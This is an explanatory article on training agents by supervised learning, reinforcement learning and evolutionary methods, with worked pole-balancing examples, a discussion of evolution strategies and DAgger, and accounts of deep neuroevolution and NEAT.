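# Evolution, reinforcement learning and supervised learning as ways to train skilled agents

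## How an agent can acquire a skill: labels, rewards and selection

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays a video game or the controller of a walking robot. Engineers usually train a neural network, or some other adjustable rule, until it does the task well, rather than programming the skill by hand. In supervised learning, the agent learns to copy correct answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it acts, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Evolutionary methods score many different agents, keep the best and make altered copies of them, so skill can build up over generations even if no single agent learns anything.

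All of these methods can train the same agent, and a very small one is enough to show how they differ.

### A controller with two weights

A classic test task is a pole hinged to a cart that runs along a track. Left alone, the pole falls over. A controller has to push the cart left or right to keep the pole up. Suppose that 50 times a second the controller observes the angle at which the pole leans and the speed at which it is tipping, and computes its push as

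push = w₁ × angle + w₂ × speed

where positive numbers point to the right. (Pushing the cart the way the pole leans brings it back under the pole.) This formula is the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions. The numbers w₁ and w₂ are its weights. For this agent, skill is nothing more than a good pair of numbers. A large neural network has billions of weights, and training it is still a search for good values.

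An episode is one attempt, from release until the pole falls or ten seconds pass. A full episode has 500 steps.

Researchers have used different kinds of feedback to train pole-balancers. Widrow and Smith used supervised learning in 1964, with a teacher that could already balance the pole. Michie and Chambers adapted the task in 1968 for a program called BOXES, whose only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

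### Training the controller three ways

For supervised learning, an expert first balances the pole while a computer records each observation together with the expert's push. Each record is a labelled example. Suppose that in one example the pole leans 3 degrees and tips at 1 degree per second, and the expert pushes with a force of 8, in arbitrary units. With both weights at 1, the controller's formula gives 3 + 1 = 4, which is 4 too little. Training raises each weight by this error times the input that the weight multiplies, times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ rises by 4 × 3 × 0.01 to 1.12, and w₂ rises by 4 × 1 × 0.01 to 1.04. The push becomes 4.4, and the error shrinks to 3.6. Thousands of such corrections bring the controller close to the expert, at least in the situations that the recording covers.

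The pair of numbers 12 and 4 is a gradient. It gives the direction of change in the weights that improves the objective fastest, which here means reducing the squared error. With two weights, the gradient can be computed by hand. In a network with many layers, an early weight affects the output only through all the layers after it. Backpropagation computes each weight's part of the gradient, starting from the error at the output and working backwards layer by layer.

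RL needs no expert. The controller drives the cart itself and receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is still up. Since nobody supplies a better push, the controller tries different ones by adding a little random variation to the push that its formula gives. In the situation above, it might push with 6 instead of 4. If the pole then stays up longer than usual, training changes the weights so that a push of about 6 becomes more likely in that situation. If the pole falls sooner than usual, training changes them in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, as in the supervised case, the change in w₁ is proportional to a difference times the angle, here 2 × 3. But the difference is now the controller's own random deviation instead of an expert's correction, and the result of the episode determines the sign and size of the change.

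One trial is weak evidence, because the push of 6 may have been a poor one that a later push corrected. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment, and averaging over many episodes is a slow way to do it. Many RL methods therefore also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. If it predicts 40 more steps before a push and 55 after it, the push already looks good before the episode ends.

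An evolutionary method uses only the total score from each episode. A simple genetic algorithm (GA) might begin with 100 controllers, each with its own random pair of weights, and run each for an episode. A controller's fitness is the number of steps the pole stays up. The 20 fittest controllers stay, and their offspring replace the other 80. An offspring might take w₁ from one parent and w₂ from another (crossover), then undergo a small random change (mutation). A parent with weights 5 and 0.2 reacts strongly to lean but barely to speed, so it overshoots and the pole swings. A parent with 0.5 and 3 damps the swings but pushes too weakly to stop a slow fall. A child with 5 and 3 may outdo both, though a sibling could just as easily end up with 0.5 and 0.2. Their fitness in the next round of episodes determines which of them stay.

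A full episode of 500 steps yields very different amounts of information depending on the method. The expert's recording contains 500 correct pushes. An RL controller gets 500 rewards, each tied to an observation and a push, but none of them shows which push would have been better. The GA gets one number, the fitness. In this example the fitness is the sum of the rewards, so RL and the GA use the same measurement, but the GA discards the record of what happened at each step.

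That makes selection an imprecise method of credit assignment. When a controller survives, so does its whole rule, including its responses to situations that never came up in the test. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of an online AI textbook, argues that a search over whole policies faces exponential growth as the number of situations increases, while a method that learns what to do in each situation separately can need only linearly or polynomially more time and memory. If the two weights were replaced with a lookup table that assigns a left or right push to each of ten situations, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tables but only 20 pairs of situation and push to judge. The argument is weaker when the agent cannot tell its situations apart, because step-by-step records can then mislead. The textbook also says that evolution sometimes finds creative solutions that other methods miss.

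### Skill without lifetime learning

A foal can stand soon after birth. It surely learns something in its first wobbly minutes, but most of the skill is inborn. An evolved controller can be an extreme case of this. Its weights are fixed before its first episode, and if they are good, it balances the pole on the first attempt. It does no lifetime learning, which is a change in behaviour that comes from the agent's own experience while it acts.

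An agent with fixed weights can still respond to what its opponent does. *Genetic Algorithms* by John Holland, who invented the method, describes how Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest evolved players for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose in every round to cooperate or defect. Three rounds can unfold in 64 ways, so they wrote each strategy as a string of 64 bits, one reply for each possible recent history. These replies did not change during play. Fitness was a strategy's average payoff. The algorithm soon found "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Further evolution produced a strategy that exploited opponents who kept cooperating when it defected, and reverted to tit for tat against the rest.

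An engineer can also freeze a controller's weights after RL or supervised training, so that it stops learning. The methods differ in how they produce the weights. The RL controller's weights changed because of its own falls, whereas each evolved controller kept its inherited weights throughout its test, and the improvement happened from one generation to the next.

Evolution can also produce agents that learn. The genome might then hold two starting weights plus a learning rate, or even a second small network that scores situations to give the agent its own reward signal. Selection acts between generations, while each agent adjusts its weights during its life. Offspring usually inherit the starting values and not the learned ones, although learning can still influence which starting values selection favours (the Baldwin effect). An evolved learner may fail its first episode and master the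 task by its tenth, so a one-episode test would badly underrate it, though the same test could be quite fair to a fixed policy.

### Selection, estimated gradients and RL problems

The name "evolution strategies" (ES) causes some confusion because it now covers methods that work quite differently. Early versions kept the better of parent and offspring. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) revived interest in the field with a method in which no variant becomes a parent. The method keeps a single set of weights, scores many random changes to it, and moves the weights by the score-weighted average of those changes. This average is in effect an estimate of the gradient, obtained by trial instead of by backpropagation.

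This makes ES more similar to RL than you might expect from its name. As Salimans and colleagues explain, both need random variation to find out what would improve the score, but they add it in different places. In the pole example, the RL controller varies each push. Under ES, a controller uses one altered pair of weights, say 1.1 and 0.9, for a whole episode, with no randomness added to its pushes. The biological terms population, mutation and fitness apply to both ES and the GA, but a GA population can contain very different controllers, while an ES population consists of small variations on a single controller.

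The phrase "reinforcement learning" names both a family of methods and a kind of problem, in which an agent must act in an environment to collect as much reward as possible without anyone telling it the right actions. Evolution is one way of solving that problem. Salimans and colleagues present ES in these terms and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games, where RL methods had become well known. A comparison of evolution with RL is therefore often a comparison of two ways to search, on the same task and with the same score. Some textbook writers, however, reserve the term RL for methods that learn during interaction, which excludes GAs. Supervised learning differs more from both, because it needs a supply of correct actions, which the RL problem does not provide.

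### Origins and present use

Alan Turing had considered most of these ideas by 1950, when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, which he thought would be easier than programming an adult mind directly. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than biological evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness need not wait for a helpful mutation to arise by chance. He also described training by reward and punishment, and had taught one such machine a few things, though he did not consider the experiment much of a success. He noted that if a pupil gets only rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed their total number, so he wanted to add other ways of communicating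 with it, such as orders in a symbolic language. His 1948 report on intelligent machinery had already mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as the criterion, a passage Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming.

Working evolutionary methods followed in the 1960s, and the German branch began with physical objects rather than agents. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) traces it to students at the Technical University of Berlin, including Ingo Rechenberg and Schwefel himself. In June 1964 the students used a simple random procedure to adjust a jointed plate in a turbulent air stream. The procedure changed all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts, then kept the new setting if it was no worse and otherwise went back to the old one. According to the paper, which a participant co-wrote, this beat both a strategy that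 adjusted one variable at a time and one that followed an approximate gradient. The group later evolved an oddly shaped nozzle for hot water that worked better than any other known design, though it took a while before anyone understood why.

Holland came to GAs while looking for a general theory of adaptation at the University of Michigan. According to *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on his work, he saw the algorithm's practical successes as a bonus. He had it working by the mid-1960s and set out the theory in a book in 1975. Holland thought earlier attempts had failed because they relied on mutation, so he made crossover the main source of variation, with mutation flipping only about one symbol in 10,000. The Berlin students had meanwhile done well with mutation alone, but they were altering the angles of plates. A slight change to an angle usually gives a slightly different plate,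 while changing one symbol in a coded rule can give a very different rule. *Adaptive Computation* acknowledges that there is still controversy over how far Holland's own principles explain the behaviour of adaptive systems.

Today's leading language models get their skill mainly from supervised learning and RL. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the text supplies the correct answer at every step. For the training that follows, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which describes a model one generation behind Google's newest, lists instruction-tuning data, RL data and human-preference data. *ESSAM* (2026), a paper on ES for language models, also calls RL a key step in training the leading systems. Until recently, evolution played only a small role in training language models. Researchers mostly applied it to small parts of a model, such as the last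 layer. When one group used a GA on a larger share of the weights, the results were usually worse than those from Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, attribute this neglect to a widespread belief that ES could not work on models of modern size. They then used ES to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, the first time this had been done successfully. Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, so evolution in these experiments refined an agent that had already learned language from labels and gradients.

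## Choosing a method from the feedback available

Engineers often cannot choose what feedback they get. A robotics team may have a skilled operator but no way to score a grasp. A chess program gets a clear result after each game but no instruction during play. Six questions about the feedback and the task help narrow the choice of method. A sensible first question is whether there is anything to copy, because a good supply of correct answers can make most of the others unnecessary.

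### Are there correct answers to copy?

If an expert can show the right actions, supervised learning is usually the place to start. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that demonstrating a grasp is often easier than writing a reward for one, and that an agent that copies an expert does not have to discover good actions by exploring.

But when a controller copies behaviour, its mistakes change the situations it faces next, whereas mislabelling one photograph does not change the next photograph. A wrong push may leave a pole leaning further than it ever did in the expert's recording. The controller then has no example of how to recover, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further from anything it has learned. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound in this way until the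 controller's performance shortfall relative to the expert grows with the square of the episode's length.

To see where the square comes from, suppose that a copy disagrees with the expert in 0.1% of the situations the expert meets, and that an episode has 100 steps. Each step carries a penalty from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The chance that the copy makes its first mistake at any given step is at most 0.001. In the worst case it never recovers and receives the full penalty on every remaining step, of which there are at most 100. Adding this up over the 100 steps where the first mistake could happen gives an extra penalty of up to 100 × 0.001 × 100 = 10, a tenth of the worst possible total. In general, the bound is T²ε for T steps and an error rate of ε.

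Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The first round is ordinary copying. Then the copy itself acts, and the expert labels each situation the copy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labels join the old ones, the copy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the collection includes the leaning poles that the copy's own mistakes produce, each labeled with the correct action.

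The better bound depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A copy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself then has an extra cost of at most u × T × ε. If u is 1, this bound is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, compared with 10 for plain copying. If recovery is slower and u is 5, the bound is 0.5. If a mistake is irreversible, as it can be for a robot on the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as 100. The bound is then 10, so DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain copying.

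Both figures are worst cases, and their error rates are measured on different episodes. An error rate of 0.1% may be much easier to reach on the expert's tidy episodes than on the copy's messier ones. DAgger's guarantee also adds a constant that does not grow with the length of the episode but could well exceed 0.1. The guarantee assumes enough rounds of training and an expert who stays available to label the data from each round.

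Later theory also gives better guarantees for plain copying. Foster and colleagues studied copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the copy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. They limit how far the copy's whole episodes can differ from the expert's, rather than counting mistakes step by step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the reward lost relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T, and if the total reward has a fixed range, the loss need not grow at all. Without further assumptions, labelling the learner's own situations cannot improve on this guarantee. The result requires that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy and that the same policy applies throughout the episode. In the group's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make copying worse.

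In practice, those requirements are often not met. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that, in tasks where the agent observes only part of the situation, the error of plain copying rose strongly with episode length, while DAgger's rose less. It suggests that this happens mainly because the learner cannot represent its expert, and less because of a shortage of samples. A shortage can still matter. In robot experiments, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding error played a large role only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. With more data, it mattered more whether the expert's actions depended on the current observation alone.

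An expert who sometimes makes mistakes is a more serious problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered an expert whose action is replaced by a random one with some fixed probability at each step, and a learner that should match the expert without the mistakes. If the probability is 5%, the chance of a 100-step recording with no mistakes is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170. For 200 steps it is about 1 in 28,000. The number of recordings that plain copying needs grows at this exponential rate as the recordings get longer, even if the learner knows exactly how the random actions are generated. If the same imperfect expert labels the situations the learner reaches, the number grows only polynomially.

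Language models that work as agents have the same problem. A software agent that edits the wrong file early on then has a history unlike any in its teacher's transcripts. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) let either the student or the teacher act on each turn, with the teacher acting less often as training went on. The teacher labelled every turn, regardless of which one had acted. Students trained this way fixed more software issues than students trained by plain copying or RL.

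Li and colleagues also fit these methods into one formula. The methods differ in whose situations the student trains on, whose actions it imitates and how much each action counts. Plain copying takes both situations and actions from the teacher and counts every action equally. DAgger keeps the teacher's actions but uses more and more of the student's situations. RL takes both from the student, so it needs a reward to separate good actions from bad.

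### Is the objective differentiable?

With labels, the error is a known function of the weights, and backpropagation computes its gradient exactly. Backpropagation can do the same for a reward if every step from the weights to the final score is a known function with a usable gradient, as in some physics simulators. In that case there is no reason to estimate the gradient from trials.

Most rewards are not like this. A game is won or lost, and a program passes or fails its tests. The controller may also make all-or-nothing choices. Suppose it can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force, depending on the sign of w₁ × angle + w₂ × speed. Raising w₁ from 1 to 1.001 will usually change none of the pushes, so the score stays the same and its slope is zero. At some slightly higher value, one push changes direction and the score may jump.

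Random variation smooths out these jumps. The average score over many noisy trials changes gradually with the weights, so its slope can be estimated from those trials. Salimans and colleagues describe two ways of smoothing the score with noise. Policy-gradient RL, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, adds noise to the actions, while ES adds it to the weights.

When a method adds noise to the actions, a trial can show that a harder push helped, and backpropagation through the policy then shows which weights to change to produce one. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) explains that such a method treats the environment as a black box but makes full use of the policy's formula. ES treats both as a black box. Its trials can show that a certain change to all the weights at once improved the score, but not which pushes were responsible.

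This gives up information, but it lets ES train policies that have no usable gradient. Salimans and colleagues mention networks that pick out one part of an image and ignore the rest, and networks that use very low-precision arithmetic. A GA can also train these, since selection needs only the scores.

### Does reward arrive at every step or only at the end?

The standard textbook objection to evolution is that it ignores most of what happens in an episode, including which states the agent visited and which actions it took there. An RL method with a value function can raise its estimate for one state as soon as the next state turns out better than expected, whereas selection happens only after the result is known and applies to the entire policy. Ignoring the step-by-step record wastes useful information when that record is reliable.

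The survey *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 2011; first published in 1999) argues that evolution does assign credit to single actions, but indirectly. Policies that contain a bad action tend to score worse and leave fewer offspring, so the action becomes rarer. The survey illustrates this with an agent that crosses a five-by-five grid by moving right or down and collects the number in each square it visits. In a population of five policies, the two that begin by moving right score 17 and 16, while the three that begin by moving down score 8, 9 and 11. Selection will therefore favour moving right, which is the correct first move.

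The example also shows how rough this kind of credit is. The average scores of policies that start right and policies that start down differ by about 7 points, but with the best possible moves afterwards, starting right is worth 17 and starting down 16. Most of the apparent advantage comes from other moves that happened to be in the same policies. A value function learned from enough experience would reflect the true difference of 1 point.

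Moriarty and colleagues have a stronger reply for agents that cannot tell their situations apart. In their example, an agent starts in a red state or a green one with equal probability. It can move from red to one blue state or from green to another, but the two blue states look the same to it. Going right gives a reward of 1 in both. Going left gives a reward of 3 in the blue state reached from red and −4 in the one reached from green. Q-learning, a common RL method that learns a value for each action in each observed state, treats the two blue states as one. Its value for left is the average of 3 and −4, which is −0.5, and its value for right is 1, so the agent always enters blue and goes right, for an average reward of 1.

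The best policy without memory goes left in blue, but enters blue only from red. From green it takes a safe alternative worth 0.75, so it averages (3 + 0.75) / 2 = 1.875. Evolution found this policy consistently over 100 runs, because it compared whole sequences of actions without estimating a value for blue.

This is a good argument against Q-learning with single-step updates, but a weaker one against RL in general. A policy-gradient method that scores complete episodes does not merge the two blue states either. An agent that remembers where it started can tell them apart and earn 3 or 1, averaging 2, which is more than the evolved policy earns. Memory is often the better fix if the designer can add it.

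Late rewards also weaken the objection. If a robot gets its only reward on reaching a goal, the record of the earlier steps contains no rewards to learn from. A method that learns a value function has to pass the final reward back through the earlier states, over many repetitions, before it can estimate the value of the first moves. An evolutionary method uses only the total reward, so it loses nothing when the reward comes late. Language models, too, often get one score for a long answer. Qiu and colleagues argue that assigning credit to separate tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) is difficult and may not help, which is part of their case for ES.

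A reward that almost never comes is a bigger problem than one that comes late. ES has no direction to move in unless some of its altered policies score better than others. RL methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, such as GRPO, get no useful signal when all the answers fail. If all the early trials score zero, the agent needs demonstrations, an easier version of the task or a reward for partial progress before either method can improve it much.

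Because evolution doesn't evaluate individual states, Moriarty and colleagues warn that it may also find the right response to a rare state and later lose it. The part of a policy that handles a state rarely seen in training has little effect on fitness, so selection does little to remove random mutations there. A table of values would keep the response, although a value function stored in a neural network can lose it too.

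### How long is an episode?

Noise in the actions and noise in the weights behave very differently as episodes get longer. In the simplest form of each method, one episode gives these estimates of the gradient:

RL: score × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

ES: score × perturbation × a constant

The score here is relative to a typical score, so a below-average episode counts as negative. Each g is the change in the weights that would make the action at that step more likely. For the pole controller's first weight, g is proportional to the random deviation in the push multiplied by the angle. The perturbation is the random change that ES made to the weights before the episode.

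Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of the two estimates, which measures how widely they scatter around the true gradient. In a hard task, where any one action is only weakly related to the final score, the variance of each estimate is roughly the variance of the score times the variance of its multiplier. For RL, the multiplier is a sum of T random terms. If the terms are uncorrelated and each has variance v, the sum has variance T × v. ES draws its perturbation once per episode, so the variance of its multiplier is the same however long the episode lasts.

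The RL sum has a variance of 10v for 10 steps and 1,000v for 1,000 steps. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, so other things being equal, the longer task needs 100 times as many episodes for an equally precise gradient. Each episode is also 100 times as long, so the total number of steps rises 10,000-fold. ES needs no additional episodes, so its total rises only 100-fold. This comparison assumes that both kinds of noise make the score vary by about the same amount.

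It also assumes that RL credits every action with the score of the whole episode, which practical RL methods avoid. One way is discounting, which gives a reward less weight the longer it comes after the action. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value. The effective length of the episode is then about 100 steps, even if the real length is 1,000. Discounting introduces bias, an error that no amount of averaging removes. If a push at step 50 sends the cart slowly towards the end of the track and it crashes there at step 450, the crash gets less than 2% of its real weight in the evaluation of that push.

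A value function can also reduce the noise. It replaces the random remainder of the episode with a prediction, so an action isn't blamed for bad luck hundreds of steps later, but a wrong prediction gives the action the wrong credit. Salimans and colleagues conclude that ES is attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value function is available. Actions in Atari games often don't have lasting effects, and the researchers credit discounting with much of RL's success there.

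The number of steps can also depend on how often the designer has the agent act. A pole controller that acts 100 times a second instead of 50 takes twice as many steps to do the same physical task, and this alone makes the simple RL estimate noisier. ES should not be affected. Salimans and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Pong by letting the agent act on every frame, or every second, third or fourth frame. ES learned about equally fast in all four cases.

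### How many weights does the policy have?

Evolution strategies should work poorly on large networks. A random perturbation of two weights has a fair chance of pointing in a useful direction, but most of a perturbation to a million weights is likely to be irrelevant. Reinforcement learning avoids this form of the problem because it varies only the actions, then uses backpropagation to calculate from the result how to change each weight.

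Vemula and colleagues put this into formulas. They derived upper bounds on the number of trials each approach needs to reach a point where the objective is nearly flat, to within a tolerance τ. Leaving out constants, the bounds are

noise in the weights: d² / τ³

noise in the actions: p² × H⁴ / τ⁴

where d is the number of weights, p is the number of values that make up one action and H is the number of steps in an episode. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the first bound by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Doubling the episode length multiplies the second by 16 and leaves the first unchanged.

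Ignoring the constants and the tolerance, the bounds are equal when d = p × H². With a single push per step, they are equal at 100 weights for a 10-step episode and at a million weights for a 1,000-step episode. This is only a rough guide, because an upper bound gives a number of trials that is enough, and a method may need far fewer. The analysis also assumes that the objective is smooth and that the total cost stays within a fixed range however long the episode is. A flat point may also not be the best policy.

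The group's experiments followed the pattern. In one, a network with 21,840 weights had to recognise handwritten digits. It received a reward of 1 or −1 for each guess but was never given the right answer. Each episode was a single step, and noise in the actions worked better than noise in the weights. For two simulated bodies with simple linear controllers, noise in the actions did better over short episodes, but noise in the weights overtook it as the episodes grew longer.

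Qiu and colleagues trained language models with billions of weights using ES with only 30 perturbations per update, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Taken at face value, the d² bound would make ES hopeless for models this large. Explaining why so few perturbations can be enough requires looking at how ES averages them, but part of the answer is that the number of weights can greatly overstate how hard the search is.

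Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that receives every input twice, each copy with its own weight. In the pole controller, the push would become a × angle + b × angle + c × speed + e × speed. There are four weights instead of two, but only the sums a + b and c + e affect the push, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes nothing. Once the engineer has rescaled the noise and the step size, ES behaves as it did with two weights. Its behavior depends on the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which changing the weights affects the score.

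In large networks the effective dimension may be far below the number of weights, especially if the network learned most of the skill in pre-training. Salimans and colleagues got slightly better results on Atari with a larger network than with a smaller one. Engineers rarely know the effective dimension in advance, so when a network has many weights, it is better to try ES on a small scale first than to rule it out.

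### How costly is a trial?

RL and evolution both learn from attempts, many of them bad. Suppose a GA tests 100 pole controllers in each of 100 generations, for ten seconds each. That is 10,000 episodes, or about 28 hours of running time on one real cart, not counting repairs. A simulator could run each generation's 100 tests at once without damaging any equipment. Moriarty and colleagues recommend simulation for both RL and evolution, since either may try dangerous actions before it finds good ones.

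If no simulator exists, trials take more time and money, so methods that learn more from each one are a better choice. Learning from expert recordings requires no trials by the agent, and an RL method with a value function can learn from every step. DAgger lies in between, because the half-trained agent has to act and someone has to label what it did. When trials take little time and money, a method that wastes most of the information in an episode may still be the quickest to run.

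Many projects combine methods. For example, they may train an agent to copy an expert until it sometimes succeeds, then use rewards to improve it. The useful feedback can therefore change from one stage of training to the next.

| Condition | Method favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many clean expert recordings, and a network that can represent the expert's policy | Supervised learning from the recordings | Every step comes with an answer, and errors need not compound |
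| Few or noisy recordings, but an expert who can go on labelling | DAgger or a similar method | The agent gets answers for the situations it reaches itself |
| A score with a usable slope all the way back to the weights | Backpropagation | Exact gradients make trial and error unnecessary |
| Informative reward at each step, in situations the agent can tell apart | RL with a value function | The record of states and actions is worth using |
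| Short episodes and a high effective dimension | RL | Noise in the actions avoids a search over all the weights |
| Long episodes, lasting effects and no good value function | ES | The noise in its gradient estimate does not grow with episode length |
| A policy with parts that have no usable gradient | ES or a GA | Both need only the score |
| Situations that look alike, and an agent without memory | Evolution, or RL that scores whole episodes | Neither has to put a value on an ambiguous observation |
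| Slow, expensive or dangerous trials | Supervised learning first, then RL or evolution in a simulator | The agent makes fewer of its mistakes in the real world |

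## Evolving agents by selection and mutation

The genetic algorithm that trained the pole controller searched for only two weights and used crossover, mixing the weights of two parents. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Felipe Such, Jeff Clune and colleagues used an even simpler genetic algorithm, without crossover, to evolve networks with over four million weights. Each network played an Atari game from the pixels on the screen.

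### The algorithm step by step

For Atari, the procedure was:

1. Create 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Let each network play one episode. Its fitness is the game score.
3. Keep the 20 networks with the highest fitness as parents.
4. Let the top ten networks play 30 more episodes each. The one with the best average becomes the elite. After the first generation, the previous elite is also a candidate.
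5. Copy the elite into the next generation unchanged.
6. Make 1,000 offspring. For each one, pick a parent at random, copy it, and add a small random number to every weight. These numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.002.
7. Return to step 2, and stop when the training budget runs out.

The mutations are small compared with the weights. In this setup, a neuron with 2,500 inputs starts with weights whose typical size is 0.02, so one mutation changes each weight by about a tenth. Most offspring therefore play much like their parents, and some play slightly better. With larger mutations, the search covers a wider range of agents, but offspring lose more of their parents' skill. Copying the elite unchanged, which is called elitism, prevents a generation of bad mutations from wiping out the best agent.

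The population has to be large enough for some mutations to be improvements. *Deep Neuroevolution* used 1,000 networks for Atari but 12,500 for a simulated humanoid. Easier problems need fewer networks. In *Learning to shine* (2025), a similar genetic algorithm evolved networks that use light to drive a material through a phase transition. A population of 10 failed to converge, while all three runs with a population of 100 reached the best solution.

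The evolved Atari players did about as well overall as players from established RL methods. With enough random networks, a few may play well by chance, so to check whether selection helped, Such and colleagues gave random sampling about the same amount of computation. The genetic algorithm scored higher than random sampling on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine.

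### Why the best agents play again

Each Atari episode begins with a random delay of up to 30 steps, so the same network can get different scores on different attempts. Suppose that all 1,000 networks are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. The highest of 1,000 single scores will then typically be more than 300 points above the average by chance. Averaging a network's scores over 30 new episodes reduces the random error to about 18 points (100/√30), small enough to reveal most differences that matter.

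These repeats add 300 episodes to each generation's 1,000, and they only improve the choice of the elite. The 20 parents still qualify on a single episode, so some will qualify by luck. This does limited harm because their offspring are scored on their own episodes in the next generation. For the published results, the group tested the best elite of each run on another 200 episodes.

### Storing a network as a list of seeds

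At four bytes per weight, a network with four million weights takes up about 16 megabytes, and a generation of 1,000 networks about 16 gigabytes. Sending that much data between computers every generation would be slow, but Such and colleagues found a way to send almost none of it.

A computer's random number generator is not truly random. If it starts from the same number, called a seed, it always produces the same sequence. One seed is therefore enough to recreate a network's initial weights, and one more seed recreates each mutation:

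weights = initial weights (seed 0) + 0.002 × noise (seed 1) + 0.002 × noise (seed 2) + …

Each seed in the Atari experiments was 28 bits long, or 3.5 bytes. A network produced by 500 mutations needs 501 seeds, which take up about 1,750 bytes instead of 16 million, a reduction by a factor of about 9,000. After 1,000 mutations, the list would take up about 3,500 bytes. The group's final Atari networks shrank by factors of 8,000 to 50,000.

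The length of the list of seeds depends on the number of mutations, not the size of the network, so a network ten times larger would need no more seeds. However, a computer has to replay the mutations to recover the weights. The method also works only for networks that evolved this way, because backpropagation doesn't build a network from a list of random mutations.

### Evolving the structure of the network

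So far the designer has chosen how many neurons there are and how they connect. Evolution can make these choices too, but then crossover becomes difficult. Suppose two networks have the same three hidden neurons, one in the order A, B, C and the other in the order C, B, A. The networks do the same thing, but a child that takes its first neuron from the second parent and the other two from the first parent gets C, B, C and loses A. With n hidden neurons there are n! equivalent orders (six for three neurons, over three million for ten), and networks with different structures are even harder to match up.

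*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, a method that can combine neural networks with different structures. Whenever a mutation creates a new connection, NEAT gives it the next number from a counter shared by the whole population. Descendants inherit the number, so two connections with the same number have the same origin. In crossover, NEAT lines up the connections that share a number and takes each from either parent at random. If only one parent has a connection, the child inherits it only when that parent is the fitter one.

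A mutation can add a connection between two existing neurons or insert a neuron into an existing connection. The inserted neuron's incoming connection gets a weight of 1 and its outgoing connection gets the old weight, so the network behaves almost as before. New structure still usually lowers fitness at first, because its weights need a few generations to adjust, and ordinary selection would eliminate it before then.

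NEAT protects new structures by dividing the population into species. For small networks, the distance between two of them is

distance = number of unmatched connections + 0.4 × average weight difference

and in most of the experiments a distance above 3 put them in different species. Two networks with three unmatched connections and an average weight difference of 0.5 are 3.2 apart, so they would not belong together. Each network's fitness is then divided by the size of its species. Suppose that 95 networks with an average fitness of 50 form one species, and five networks with a new structure and an average fitness of 40 form another. Each species gets offspring in proportion to its total adjusted fitness, which equals its average fitness. In the next generation of 100, the old species gets about 56 places and the new one 44. The new structure has time to improve, even though its members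 currently score lower.

NEAT also starts with small networks, which have no hidden neurons and connect the inputs directly to the outputs. Added neurons and connections accumulate only if the networks that have them do well, which keeps the number of weights low throughout the search.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a harder version of pole balancing, in which the cart carries two poles of different lengths. When the controller could not observe any speeds, NEAT needed about 33,000 trials to find a solution. The best earlier method, which used a fixed structure and restarted with a new number of neurons whenever it got stuck, needed about 169,000. On the easier version with speeds, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers then removed parts of NEAT on the easier version:

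| Version | Average trials to a solution | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random structures at the start | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random structures at the start, and no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed structure with ten hidden neurons | 30,239 | 80% |

The averages leave out the failed runs. Growth from a small network clearly matters most. Stanley and Miikkulainen say the version without species was slow because it lost diversity, but that version also started from random structures, and a version with species that started the same way was almost as slow. Species seem to have mainly improved reliability, though the evidence is only five failures in 20 runs without them, compared with one with them. A cleaner test was hard to design because, without species, new structures would not survive long enough for small networks to grow.

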